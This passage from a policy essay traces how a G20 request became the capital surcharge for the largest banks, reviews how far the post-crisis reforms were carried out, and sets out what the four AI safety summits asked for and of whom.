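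Helleiner also worried that the Board's future depended on the G20 leaders' forum, whose own future was hard to predict, and suggested that reporting to an IMF committee might be steadier. The leaders have kept meeting, and the Board's regular letters to finance ministers have made it less dependent on the leaders' attention. In 2010 Helleiner expected that if the more ambitious plans failed, the Board would survive in a smaller role, sharing information, giving early warnings and helping national regulators work together.

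## From a leaders' request to a national rule: the capital surcharge for the largest banks

The largest banks must hold more capital than other banks because their failure would do more damage. This extra requirement, the surcharge, started with a request from G20 leaders at Pittsburgh in September 2009. The Board, the Basel Committee and national regulators each worked on it before it took full effect in January 2019.

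The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks* (2019) gives the reasons for treating these banks differently. A bank pursuing its own profit has little reason to consider the losses its failure would cause others. If lenders expect the government to rescue a very large bank, they worry less about its risks, and the bank can take more of them. Economists call this moral hazard. The Committee wanted a global minimum because the failure of one of these banks could hurt other banks and economies in many countries.

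### Nine years from request to rule

| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | G20 leaders, Pittsburgh | Asked the Board to propose measures by the end of October 2010 |
| November 2010 | G20 leaders, Seoul | Endorsed the Board's framework |
| 2011 | Basel Committee | Adopted a method for scoring banks |
| November 2011 | The Board, at the time of the Cannes summit | Named the first group of banks |
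| November 2012 | The Board | Sorted the banks into "buckets", each with its own surcharge |
| December 2014 | US Federal Reserve | Proposed a rule for American banks |
| July 2015 | US Federal Reserve | Adopted the rule |
| January 2016 to January 2019 | National authorities | Phased in the surcharge |

In the G20's *Leaders' Statement* (2009) from Pittsburgh, the leaders wrote that standards for systemically important institutions should be "commensurate with the costs of their failure". They gave the Board thirteen months to propose "possible measures" and mentioned several, including extra capital, liquidity requirements and closer supervision, but did not ask for a surcharge outright.

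At Seoul, the leaders endorsed a report that set out a firmer version of the idea. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Systemically important bank buffers* (2019), the report aimed to have these institutions fund more of their business with money that can absorb losses while the institutions are still operating. The leaders left the Committee to work out how much more, and for which banks.

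The Board used the Committee's method to pick the first group of banks in November 2011 and has updated the list every November since, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

### How the scoring works

The score measures how much harm a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail, so a very safe bank can have a high score.

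The Committee scores each bank against a sample made up mainly of the world's 75 largest banks. The score has five categories, each weighted 20%.

| Category | What the Committee counts |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, meaning loans, other assets and some commitments |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the bank's home country |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms, and securities the bank has issued |
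| Substitutability (how hard the bank would be to replace) | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting of shares and bonds, trading volume |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale |

These categories contain thirteen indicators. There were twelve until the Committee added trading volume, which first counted in the assessment of end-2021 data. The formula for each indicator is:

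Indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ sample total) × 10,000

The result is in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3% of the sample total scores 300. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's page of data behind the scores, *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, lists the sample's total exposures as €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024. A size score of 300 would have meant exposures of about €3.4 trillion.

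The Committee combines the indicators into a score for each category, averages the five category scores and rounds the result. A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, and listed banks are sorted into buckets that each cover 100 points.

Take a bank that scores 300 for size, 280 for interconnectedness, 200 for substitutability, 260 for complexity and 210 for cross-border activity:

(300 + 280 + 200 + 260 + 210) ÷ 5 = 250

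A bank with a score of 250 is in the second bucket, which runs from 230 to 329 and has a surcharge of 1.5% of risk-weighted assets. If the bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the surcharge adds $15 billion to the capital it must hold.

All $15 billion must be common equity, which is mostly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. Other international banks need common equity of at least 4.5%, plus a 2.5% buffer for bad times. With the surcharge, the bank in the example needs 8.5%, or $85 billion. If it falls short of the surcharge, it must agree with its supervisor on a plan to rebuild its capital, and it faces limits on dividends until it has rebuilt the capital.

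The bank could save $5 billion by lowering its score to 229, which would put it in the first bucket. But its score also depends on the other banks in the sample. If all the banks shrank by the same proportion, no bank's score would change.

### The current list

The Board published its latest list on 25 November 2026. It has the same 29 banks as the year before, and only two changed buckets, as Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reported. BNP Paribas moved up from the second bucket to the third, and Mitsubishi UFJ moved down from the second to the first. The table applies those two moves to the 2025 list.

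| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank, BPCE, ING, Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto-Dominion, Wells Fargo |

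The Committee left the top bucket empty on purpose. If a bank grew into it, the bank's surcharge would rise by one percentage point, and the Committee would add another empty bucket above that one, with a surcharge of 4.5%.

A higher surcharge takes effect in January, fourteen months after the list comes out, so BNP Paribas has until January 2028 to prepare. A reduction takes effect immediately unless the national authorities delay it.

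### A stricter version in American law

The Basel surcharge is soft law, so American banks must hold the extra capital because of a rule issued by the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, which also supervises large banking groups. The Fed issued the rule under section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, in which Congress told it to set tougher standards for large banking groups and to make those standards stricter as a group's risks to the financial system increase.

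The Fed proposed its rule in December 2014 and adopted it on 20 July 2015. The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015) sets out two ways to calculate the surcharge, and a bank must use whichever gives the higher result. Method 1 is the Basel method. Method 2 differs from it in three ways:

- It replaces substitutability with the bank's use of short-term wholesale funding, which is borrowing from professional lenders who can quickly take their money back.
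- It doubles the scores, which generally leads to a higher surcharge.
- It divides a bank's figures by fixed totals, based on averages for 2012 and 2013, instead of the sample's latest totals.

Suppose that the bank in the earlier example were American, that wholesale funding added as much to its score as substitutability had, and that the fixed totals matched the current ones. Its method 2 score would be 500 instead of 250. The surcharge would then be 2.5%, so the bank would need $25 billion instead of $15 billion.

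The Fed wanted the expected damage from a giant bank (the chance of failure multiplied by the harm) to be about the same as for a large bank not on the list. If a bank's failure would do three times as much harm, the bank should have enough capital to make failure a third as likely. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Fed, said banks could either hold substantially more capital or reduce the harm their failure would do (Federal Reserve Board (2015)). The Fed estimated surcharges of 1.0% to 4.5% for the eight American banks it expected the rule to cover.

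Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor who presented the rule, thought the Basel surcharges were too small. In his *Opening Statement on Global Systemically Important Banking Organization Capital Surcharge Final Rule* (2015), he called them "toward the low end of the reasonable range suggested by economic analysis". The Basel standard is a minimum, so the Fed was free to set higher surcharges.

The difference is still large. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues, 2026) compares the requirements for all 29 banks at the end of 2025. The American banks' average surcharge was 1.81% on the Board's list, and the US method added another 1.34 percentage points.

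Part of that gap may come from the fixed totals. The Fed adopted them after banks complained that under the Basel method they could all reduce their risks and still get the same surcharges. But the Fed acknowledged that with fixed totals, a bank's score can rise simply because the economy grows. The Basel sample's total exposures grew by 69% in euros between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024. Leaving exchange rates aside, a bank that grew at that rate would have kept the same size score under method 1, but its score would have risen by roughly 69% under method 2. The Fed promised to review the figures periodically. A package of US proposals now under discussion would recalibrate the surcharge, according to *Basel III*, a briefing by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars.

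### Which decisions were political?

The leaders decided that the most important banks should face tougher standards, and they set the date for the Board's proposals. At Cannes they also agreed that the extra capital requirement would start in 2016. They did not choose the indicators, the weights or the cut-off score, and they probably had no view on details such as how much hard-to-value assets should count.

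The size of the surcharge is harder to classify. The Basel Committee describes its choice of level as a "policy judgement". Economic analysis produced a range of reasonable levels, and the Committee and the Fed chose different ones. Central bankers and supervisors made the choice, but it was a political one, because it meant deciding how much cost banks and their customers should bear now to make a future crisis less likely.

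Some choices that look technical affect how much capital particular banks need. The Committee found that substitutability was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody (holding assets for clients) more than it had intended, so it capped the score for that category at 500. In the Committee's example, an imaginary bank scores about 837 for substitutability before the cap. The cap lowers its overall score from 350 to 283, which moves it from the 2.0% bucket to the 1.5% bucket. If the bank had $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the cap would reduce the capital it needs by $5 billion.

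Giving the five categories equal weight was also a choice. One commenter on the US proposal argued that the weights had no clear empirical basis, and another that size counted too much because big banks tend to score highly on the other indicators as well. The Fed kept the weights, reasoning that each category contributes to the damage a bank's failure would do. That is a reason to include all five categories, but it doesn't explain why they should count equally.

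The cut-off of 130 mattered less, at least for American banks. When the Fed proposed its rule, the eighth-highest American score was 146 and the ninth-highest was 51. Any cut-off between those two scores would have covered the same eight banks, so the Fed used 130 to match the international standard.

Supervisors can also propose overriding the formula by moving a bank to a different bucket, although the Committee expects this to be rare and wants verifiable evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the requirement than to raise it, which makes it harder for a country to protect its own banks. The Committee then makes recommendations, and the Board and national authorities make the final decision, which is therefore partly up to the finance ministries in the Board's Plenary.

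### What the banks asked for and what they got

The Fed received 21 public comments on its proposal from banks, trade associations, advocacy groups and individuals, and some commenters also met with its staff. Several commenters objected to the size of the surcharges. *Draft Final Rule* (2015), a staff memo that Tarullo sent to the other governors, describes how the Fed responded.

| Request or objection | The Fed's response |
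|---|---|
| Surcharges lacked enough supporting analysis | Largely kept the levels and published a paper explaining them |
| Scores should not depend on other banks | Adopted fixed totals for method 2 |
| Wholesale funding counted too heavily | Cut the top weight for non-financial clients' deposits from 50% to 25%, and for other unsecured funding from 100% to 75% |
| Exclude the bank's own short positions (bets that prices will fall) | Reduced their weight |
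| Exclude clients' short positions | Refused |
| Exclude loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other banks | Refused |

The banks had more success changing the measurements than the surcharge levels. But lower weights reduce a bank's score, so a concession on measurement can be worth as much as a lower surcharge. The Fed gave reasons for its changes. For example, it cut the weights for unsecured funding because another rule already made large banks invest much of that money in assets they could easily sell. Banks made this argument, but it is reasonable, and the Fed's agreement does not show that it gave in to pressure.

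On the day the Fed adopted the rule, The Clearing House (2015), a trade group for large banks, welcomed some improvements but complained that "significant flaws" remained. The immediate cost was probably modest, though. Fed staff estimated that almost all of the eight banks already had enough capital to meet the full surcharge, more than three years before it was due.

### The rule on loss-absorbing capacity

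The surcharge makes a bank's failure less likely, but not impossible. A second rule, on total loss-absorbing capacity, took much the same route from a G20 request to national requirements. It requires the listed banks to keep a minimum amount of capital and long-term debt that authorities can write off or turn into shares if the bank fails. Investors then bear the losses and provide the new capital, which reduces the need for a government rescue. The Board issued the standard in November 2015, a year after consulting on it. The minimum was 16% of risk-weighted assets from January 2019 and 18% from January 2022, with later dates for banks from emerging economies. This time the Board wrote the main standard itself, because it leads the international work on handling failed banks. In 2016 the Basel Committee added rules for banks that invest in such debt, to make one bank's failure less likely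 to weaken others, and in 2017 it set out what banks must disclose.

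## What the handover achieved and where it fell short

The home countries of the largest banks have broadly adopted the surcharge and the rule on loss-absorbing capacity. The G20's other reforms have had mixed results. A project to make payments between countries faster and cheaper has so far made little difference to the people who send them.

### The first scores

In September 2010, Stéphane Rottier and Nicolas Véron scored the 47 Washington actions for Bruegel. They gave each action up to 5 points for how far anyone had carried it out, up to 3 for consistency between countries, and up to 2 for follow-up. They relied on G20 and Board progress reports, other official publications and the press, and used their own judgement where people disagreed about what counted as success. The average score is 5.7 out of 10.

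They also grouped the actions by who led the work.

| Lead body | Actions | Carried out (out of 5) | Total (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities | 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| The Board | 8 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Standard-setting bodies | 18 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| IMF, World Bank and OECD | 11 | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Rottier and Véron concluded that implementation was better when the lead body had its own staff, money and freedom to take the initiative. But the bodies also had different kinds of task, which weakens the case for handing work to strong international bodies on this evidence. The Basel Committee got 9 points for harmonising the definition of capital before it had published the final text, while national authorities got 2 for the continuing task of combating market manipulation and fraud. The Board's best score, 8, was for its own enlargement, and its average without that action would be 4.1.

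The grouping is also debatable. Under the Washington plan, national authorities had the main responsibility for 19 actions, but Bruegel put only 10 in that group. For example, national authorities were supposed to review their bankruptcy laws, but Bruegel named the IMF as the lead body. Moving that action, which scored 7, to the national group would raise the group's average to 3.5. The ranking would stay the same, but I would treat it as rough.

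### The Quarles review

Fifteen years later, South Africa, which then held the G20 presidency, asked the Board to review how it monitors the reforms, amid concern that members were losing their commitment. Randal Quarles, a former chair of the Board, led the work with four members of its Plenary. Their interim report is the Financial Stability Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025).

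Quarles and the group did no new monitoring and relied on published reports, many of which are based on what countries say about themselves. They had also helped to run the institution they were judging, and for both reasons their criticisms are more convincing than their praise.

| Reform | State in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Bank capital and liquidity rules of 2010 | Widely adopted, often long after the deadline |
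| Final Basel rules of 2017 | In force in most member countries, with some large gaps |
| Loss-absorbing capacity for the largest banks | In place in every major home or host country except Brazil |
| Powers and plans for failing firms | More advanced for banks than for insurers |
| Privately traded derivatives | Nearly complete in the main markets |
| Pay | Banks ahead of insurers and asset managers |
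| Money market funds and other investment funds | Uneven |
| Crypto-assets | Some progress, but few countries have finished rules for global stablecoins |

Members have generally made the most progress in carrying out the measures they agreed soon after the crisis. Quarles's group suggested that the memory of the crisis may have motivated them, and that COVID-19 may have shifted regulators' attention later, but it chose to leave a full study of the causes for later. Countries have also had less time to carry out the newer recommendations, so the pattern does not prove that governments lost interest.

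When the Financial Stability Board announced the review in June 2025, it said the final report would assess its monitoring tools and recommend improvements. A second report came out in October 2026. The summary in the Board's *Reports to the G20* emphasizes policy development, which comes before monitoring, and how the Board could approach it so that members are more likely to carry the policies out.

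### Bank capital

Basel III is the set of bank rules the Basel Committee wrote after the crisis. The Committee published the main capital and liquidity standards in 2010. The final part, published in 2017, changes how banks calculate risk-weighted assets and includes an "output floor", which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models.

Countries were supposed to start applying the final part on 1 January 2023. By the end of September 2025, the output floor and the new rules on credit risk and operational risk (losses from fraud or failed systems, for example) were in effect in around 80% of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions. The new rules on market risk (losses on a bank's trading) were in effect in nearly 40%. More than 40% of the jurisdictions had put the final standards into effect only in the previous twelve months, at least 21 months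 late.

In March 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) reported that about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding standards or would do so shortly, and that the rest had at least communicated their plans.

These percentages count the United States as one member out of 27, although its banks are among the largest in the world. The gaps look more serious when members are weighted by market size.

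| | Credit risk, operational risk and output floor | Market risk |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No final rules. A 2023 proposal failed and new proposals are under discussion | No final rules |
| European Union | In force | Final rules, but a delayed start |
| United Kingdom | Due to start at the beginning of 2027 | Final rules, but a delayed start |

Quarles's group calculated that Basel III will have taken nearly 20 years from its start to full adoption. The group argued that this delay is more than a matter of timing, because banks and the firms they deal with keep changing while the rules are being adopted.

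A country can also adopt a Basel standard on time but weaken it. The Basel Committee therefore compares national rules with its own text. It reviewed every member's capital rules between 2012 and 2016, and every member's rules on short-term liquidity between 2014 and 2017. Reviews of stable funding and of large loans to single borrowers followed between 2018 and 2025. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, a Risk.net article, reported that the Committee had found 98 flaws in national rules and that countries had dealt with most of them. However, the Committee's follow-up relied on the countries' own reports. Its reviews of the final risk-weighting rules and of the simple limit on borrowing began in 2025, and the last are due in the second quarter of 2030.

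Large banks have much more capital than the rules generally require. Their common equity averaged 13.9% of risk-weighted assets in mid-2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements. The general requirement is 7%, which includes the buffer for bad times but not surcharges or extra demands from a bank's own supervisor. If the final Basel III rules had applied in full, the banks in the sample would have had a combined shortfall of only €1 billion.

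In 2021 the Board published an evaluation of the reforms for banks that are "too big to fail". It found that the reforms had made these banks more resilient and easier to wind down, and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs.

Some of this might have happened without the Board. The Basel Committee was older than the Board, and its first capital accord had spread around the world without the G20's help. The United States and the EU ran stress tests on their banks in 2009 and 2010, and governments put capital into banks directly. Lenders might also have insisted on safer banks after the financial crisis.

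The difference the handover made can't be measured well, because the major financial centres all belong to the Board, leaving no comparable group outside it. My guess is that capital would have risen anyway, but by a smaller amount and less evenly across countries. Without common standards and deadlines, each government would have had more reason to fear losing business by tightening its rules alone.

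### Derivatives

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower will default. Before the crisis, banks traded many of them privately, and regulators could not see who owed what to whom. At Pittsburgh the G20 leaders agreed on four changes:

- Firms would report their trades to central databases.
- They would trade standardised contracts on exchanges or electronic platforms where appropriate.
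- They would clear standardised contracts through central counterparties by the end of 2012. A central counterparty stands between the buyer and the seller and pays one if the other defaults.
- Contracts that did not go through a central counterparty would carry higher capital requirements.

Bruegel gave the earlier Washington action on derivatives 4 points out of 10. By September 2010 countries' rules were already diverging, and firms could take advantage of the differences.

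Quarles's group found that the countries where the vast majority of trading takes place now have comprehensive rules on reporting, clearing and electronic trading. The remaining members account for little of the market, but they are making little progress. The number of members with comprehensive reporting rules had not risen in five years.

The national rules also work poorly together. In some cases the law prevents an authority from sharing its trade data with authorities in other countries. If a bank reports half of its trades in one country and half in another, each regulator may see modest debts when the total is dangerous. One of the main reasons for the reporting rules was to show regulators the total risk, but the rules could be in force in both countries and still fail to do so.

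In a 2019 study for Japan's G20 presidency, the Board found that differences in rules can also discourage firms from doing business across borders. But it found that some separation between markets can be useful, because it makes a shock in one country less likely to spread to others.

Clearing has reduced risk but has also moved some of it to central counterparties, which now handle so much of the market that the failure of a big one would be a serious problem. Quarles's group looked for evidence that countries had carried out the Board's standard for handling such a failure and did not find enough to be reassured.

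### Credit Suisse

The Board's 2011 standard for failing financial firms has twelve parts, called the Key Attributes. It covers "resolution", in which authorities take control of a failing firm, keep its vital services running and make its investors bear the losses. Writing off the firm's debt or turning it into shares is called a "bail-in".

Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank on the Board's list, failed in March 2023. This was the most important failure of a financial firm since the crisis. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan but instead arranged a takeover by UBS, the country's other giant bank, with public support.

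In October 2023 the Board concluded that the Key Attributes were still a credible framework. It said that loss-absorbing capacity, bank-specific planning, temporary public funding and cooperation between countries had limited the damage. It recommended improvements in five areas, including public funding and making bail-ins work in practice.

The Board was judging its own standard, and I find the word "credible" generous. The authorities had the plan available but chose something else, so nobody knows whether the plan would have worked. Still, the outcome was much better than Lehman's in 2008.

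The monitoring had also missed a weakness in countries' arrangements for funding banks in resolution. Even a bank with enough capital may need a lot of cash quickly, because nervous customers want their money back. IMF and World Bank assessments had found gaps in these arrangements as early as 2018. But the Board's regular monitoring of bank resolution covered only five of the twelve Key Attributes, and funding was not one of them.

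The Board published a peer review of public funding on 9 October 2026, more than three years after the Credit Suisse crisis and eight years after the first warnings. The review found that members still had work to do if resolution was to remain a credible option for large banks.

The Board's 2025 report on resolution was more positive about the basics. It found that most jurisdictions had brought their systems into line with the Key Attributes, although progress was "evident but uneven", according to PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report*. Countries' resolution laws may well be more advanced than their ability to use them over a weekend.

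Quarles proposed judging the whole programme by how often authorities have to step in with emergency support. By that measure, Credit Suisse and March 2020 both count against the reforms. As the pandemic spread, investors rushed to withdraw cash from money market funds, which many of them had treated as almost as safe as a bank account, and central banks had to intervene. The Board proposed reforms for these funds in 2021, but by early 2024 only seven jurisdictions had introduced new tools or adjusted existing ones. Banks are safer than they were in 2008, but a growing share of finance takes place outside them, where the reforms are newer and weaker.

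The test is harsh, since no financial rule could have prevented a pandemic. It also does not account for crises that did not happen.

### Cross-border payments

In 2020 the G20, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, launched a roadmap to make payments between countries faster, cheaper and more transparent. The Board coordinates the work. In 2021 the G20 endorsed numerical targets, most of them due by the end of 2027, so this part of the handover is unusually easy to check.

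The Board published its latest progress report on 16 November 2026. Its figures appear in the Japanese news article *海外送金の費用、3年でほぼ変わらず FSBがG20目標の2026年進捗報告* (日本時事新聞, 2026), which reports in its headline that the cost of sending money abroad has hardly changed in three years. In the table, "retail" means ordinary payments by businesses and individuals, and "remittances" means money that people such as migrant workers send home.

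| Measure | 2023 | 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large payments between banks that arrive within an hour | 53.8% | 57% | 75% by end-2027 |
| Retail services that deliver within an hour | 34.2% | 32.9% | 75% by end-2027 |
| Remittance services that deliver within an hour | 52.6% | 60% | 75% by end-2027 |
| Retail routes that cost more than 3% | 23.7% | 15.1% | None by end-2027 |
| Average cost of sending a $200 remittance | 6.3% | 5.7% | 3% or less by 2030 |

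The 2026 figure in the last row looks better than it is because the Board changed the local-currency amounts it treats as equal to $200 in some countries. Without that change, the figure would have been 6.2%. The apparent decline in retail speed is also uncertain, because the measure uses the delivery times firms advertise, not the times payments actually take.

Expensive retail routes have become less common, but not enough to bring down the average cost. Payments between businesses cost 1.5% on average and payments between individuals 2.7%, against a target of 1%. Africa has some of the worst results. Only 26% of large bank payments to the continent arrive within an hour, compared with 74.2% of those to North America.

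The Financial Stability Board's *G20 Roadmap for Cross-border Payments* (2025) reported that the main policy work had ended, with only slight improvement for users. In March 2026 the Board held a summit in London and said it would ask its members for national action plans. Nearly all G20 members have said they will write one.

Some governments are meanwhile making the problem harder. In 2026, 39 jurisdictions, or 48% of those that answered the survey, reported rules that require firms to store data domestically, up from 23, or 31%, a year earlier. Such rules can interfere with the checks banks make on foreign payments.

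The handover has worked better when national authorities already had the power to impose what was agreed. Bank supervisors can order a bank to hold more capital, but they cannot as easily order it to replace an old computer system or charge less for a transfer. The Financial Stability Board's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) therefore calls for action by governments and private firms.

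### Rules for other people's banks

Some critics doubted from the beginning that the G20 would look after poorer countries. The Bretton Woods Project, a British group that scrutinises the IMF and the World Bank, complained in *All talk little action* (March 2009) that G20 finance ministers had ignored development and the environment and agreed on only minor changes to the financial system. A related objection is that a few rich countries write rules that everyone else has to live with.

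In reply, the Board can point to its wider membership and its regional groups. It has also appointed Ayman Al-Sayari, the governor of the Saudi central bank, to advise on how those groups can contribute more, but the groups still have no say in the Board's decisions.

The monitoring reports partly support the critics. Several members told the Board that parts of its rules on securities lending would cost more than they were worth in such small markets. Others said the standard for failing firms was not flexible enough for state-owned banks. One would expect such objections to rules written with New York and London in mind.

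Rich countries do not always follow their own rules. In September 2025, the United States had significant gaps in its adoption of the final part of Basel III, as did India, Mexico and Türkiye. A smaller country that adopted the rules on time might reasonably complain about that.

Wider membership also has a drawback. *Not all financial regulation is global*, a companion paper to the 2010 scores from Bruegel, argued that the rise of emerging economies had made it harder for countries to agree on common rules.

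The financial industry's influence is harder to determine. In 2009 twenty large financial firms assessed their own risk management, and a group of senior supervisors thought the assessments too favourable. American banks later campaigned hard against the 2023 proposal for the last part of Basel III. Quarles's group wrote only that the proposal "failed to get public acceptance". The failure shows that domestic opponents can stop a rule that their own country's officials helped to write in Basel. It does not prove that the industry captured the process, because banks were not the only opponents and regulators are supposed to listen to objections.

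### When leaders lost interest

The G20's early energy did not last. Angeloni and Pisani-Ferry (2012) thought the group had peaked in 2008 and 2009 and that its achievements in the next two years were disappointing. In a 2016 note for Brookings, Pisani-Ferry wrote that the group's focus moved to the crisis in Europe, starting with the 2011 Cannes summit.

But Angeloni and Pisani-Ferry also found more progress in the detailed technical work than was first apparent, which counts in favour of the handover. The Basel Committee finished Basel III in 2017, long after leaders had moved on to other subjects, and the Board was still publishing its list of banks every November.

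The technical bodies could keep writing rules without much attention from leaders, but they could not make countries adopt the rules. The G20 mentioned Basel III 27 times in its communiqués between 2009 and 2024, more than any other financial reform, and repeatedly urged members to implement it in full and on time. The United States, a G20 member, still has no final rules for the last part of Basel III.

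## What the AI summits decided, and whom they asked to carry it on

The Basel Committee and the Board kept working after G20 leaders had moved on to other subjects, because they had members, staff and a list of tasks to finish. Whether anyone could carry on the work of the AI summits in the same way depends on what the four summits so far asked for, and whom they asked. The Washington Action Plan of 2008 usually gave a task, a responsible body and a deadline, while the AI summit texts rarely include all three.

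### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Under its agenda for frontier AI, countries would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop policies to deal with them, including tools for safety testing. The UK Government's text sets no deadline for either task. The countries resolved to work "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", including later summits, but did not choose among them.

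Two narrower texts from the second day are more definite. One, the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), describes a review of the science. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the review, which was due before the next summit. Britain would provide the secretariat, and participating countries would send representatives to an advisory panel.

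The other text, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), came from a smaller group that included ten countries, the EU and leading AI developers, but did not include China. The governments planned to invest in their own ability to test AI models, lend each other staff and work towards shared testing methods, with shared standards to follow "in due course". The first milestone for Britain's new AI Safety Institute was to have a testing process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

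The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes some of this more boldly than the texts do, reporting that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of new models before release. In the testing statement, governments only recognise an "increasing role" in making sure outside testing happens, each under its own laws.

The summary also records several ideas that participants put off until the Korean and French summits. Some thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that governments might presume certain models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, or might test models early in training. These proposals were the most like financial rules, and the participants left them to future hosts rather than a body that could draft them.

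### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea organised the second summit together. In the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU supported creating more AI safety institutes and linking them more closely. An annex, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), adds a "shared ambition to develop an international network". The leaders also intended to "report progress", but did not say to whom.

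The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they wanted to identify thresholds, the points at which a frontier AI system would pose severe risks unless someone added safeguards. Their two examples of dangerous abilities were helping non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. The ministers' statement, in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), sets out a plan to work with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit.

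This is the closest any of the summit texts comes to one of the Washington actions on bank rules, with a specific technical task and a date less than nine months away. But the ministers did not choose anyone to write the proposals. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

Sixteen companies also made commitments at Seoul, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, China's Zhipu.ai and South Korea's Samsung. The full text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the French summit. The company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and explain how it would stay below them. It would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

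The companies were setting individual thresholds while ministers were still planning to discuss common ones. The banking equivalent would be letting each bank choose its own minimum capital after talking to its supervisor. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in checking that they followed their frameworks, but the text does not assign that job to anyone.

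### Paris and New Delhi

The French hosts of the February 2025 Paris summit widened the subject. The summit's statement, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy and public-interest uses. On safety, the signatories commended the first two summits and wrote "we note the voluntary commitments launched there", but did not mention thresholds. They promised to keep addressing the risks AI poses to reliable information, and named four other events, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand, to follow up on their commitments.

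The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit statement, the Business Standard reported. Britain had started the summit series fifteen months earlier, and many of the leading AI companies are American. China signed. The Canadian copy of the statement lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counts 61 countries.

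The Paris participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, so they could find a standing body when they wanted one. There was nothing similar for safety, which suggests that a shortage of suitable organisations was not the only reason and that the hosts had other priorities.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 brought the United States and Britain back. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The declaration probably won wide support more easily because it requires so little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. Its main safety item is a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can use. Companies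 also made two new voluntary commitments, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The first, to produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity, differs greatly from the promises made in Seoul.

The table lists the main safety tasks from all four summits.

| Summit and text | Task | Who would do it | Deadline | Reporting back |
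|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, declaration | Understand frontier risks and develop national policies | Signatories, through existing forums and later summits | None | None |
| Bletchley, statement on the science | Review research on frontier AI | Bengio, with a British secretariat | Next summit | Published report |
| Bletchley, testing statement | Test models before and after release | Governments, developers and the UK institute | UK institute to be ready for the next models | Share results where safe |
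| Seoul, leaders | Build a network for safety science | Institutes and similar bodies | None | "Report progress", to nobody in particular |
| Seoul, ministers | Share test data and write testing guidelines | Institutes and similar bodies | None | None |
| Seoul, ministers | Propose thresholds for severe risk | Governments, with companies and others | Before the Paris summit | Proposals "for consideration" |
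| Seoul, companies | Publish and follow safety frameworks | 16 companies | Paris summit | To the public, with more detail for home governments |
| Paris, statement | Address risks to reliable information | Signatories | None | Follow-up at other events |
| New Delhi, declaration | Share tools and benchmarks | Nobody in particular | None | None |

### Work that continued

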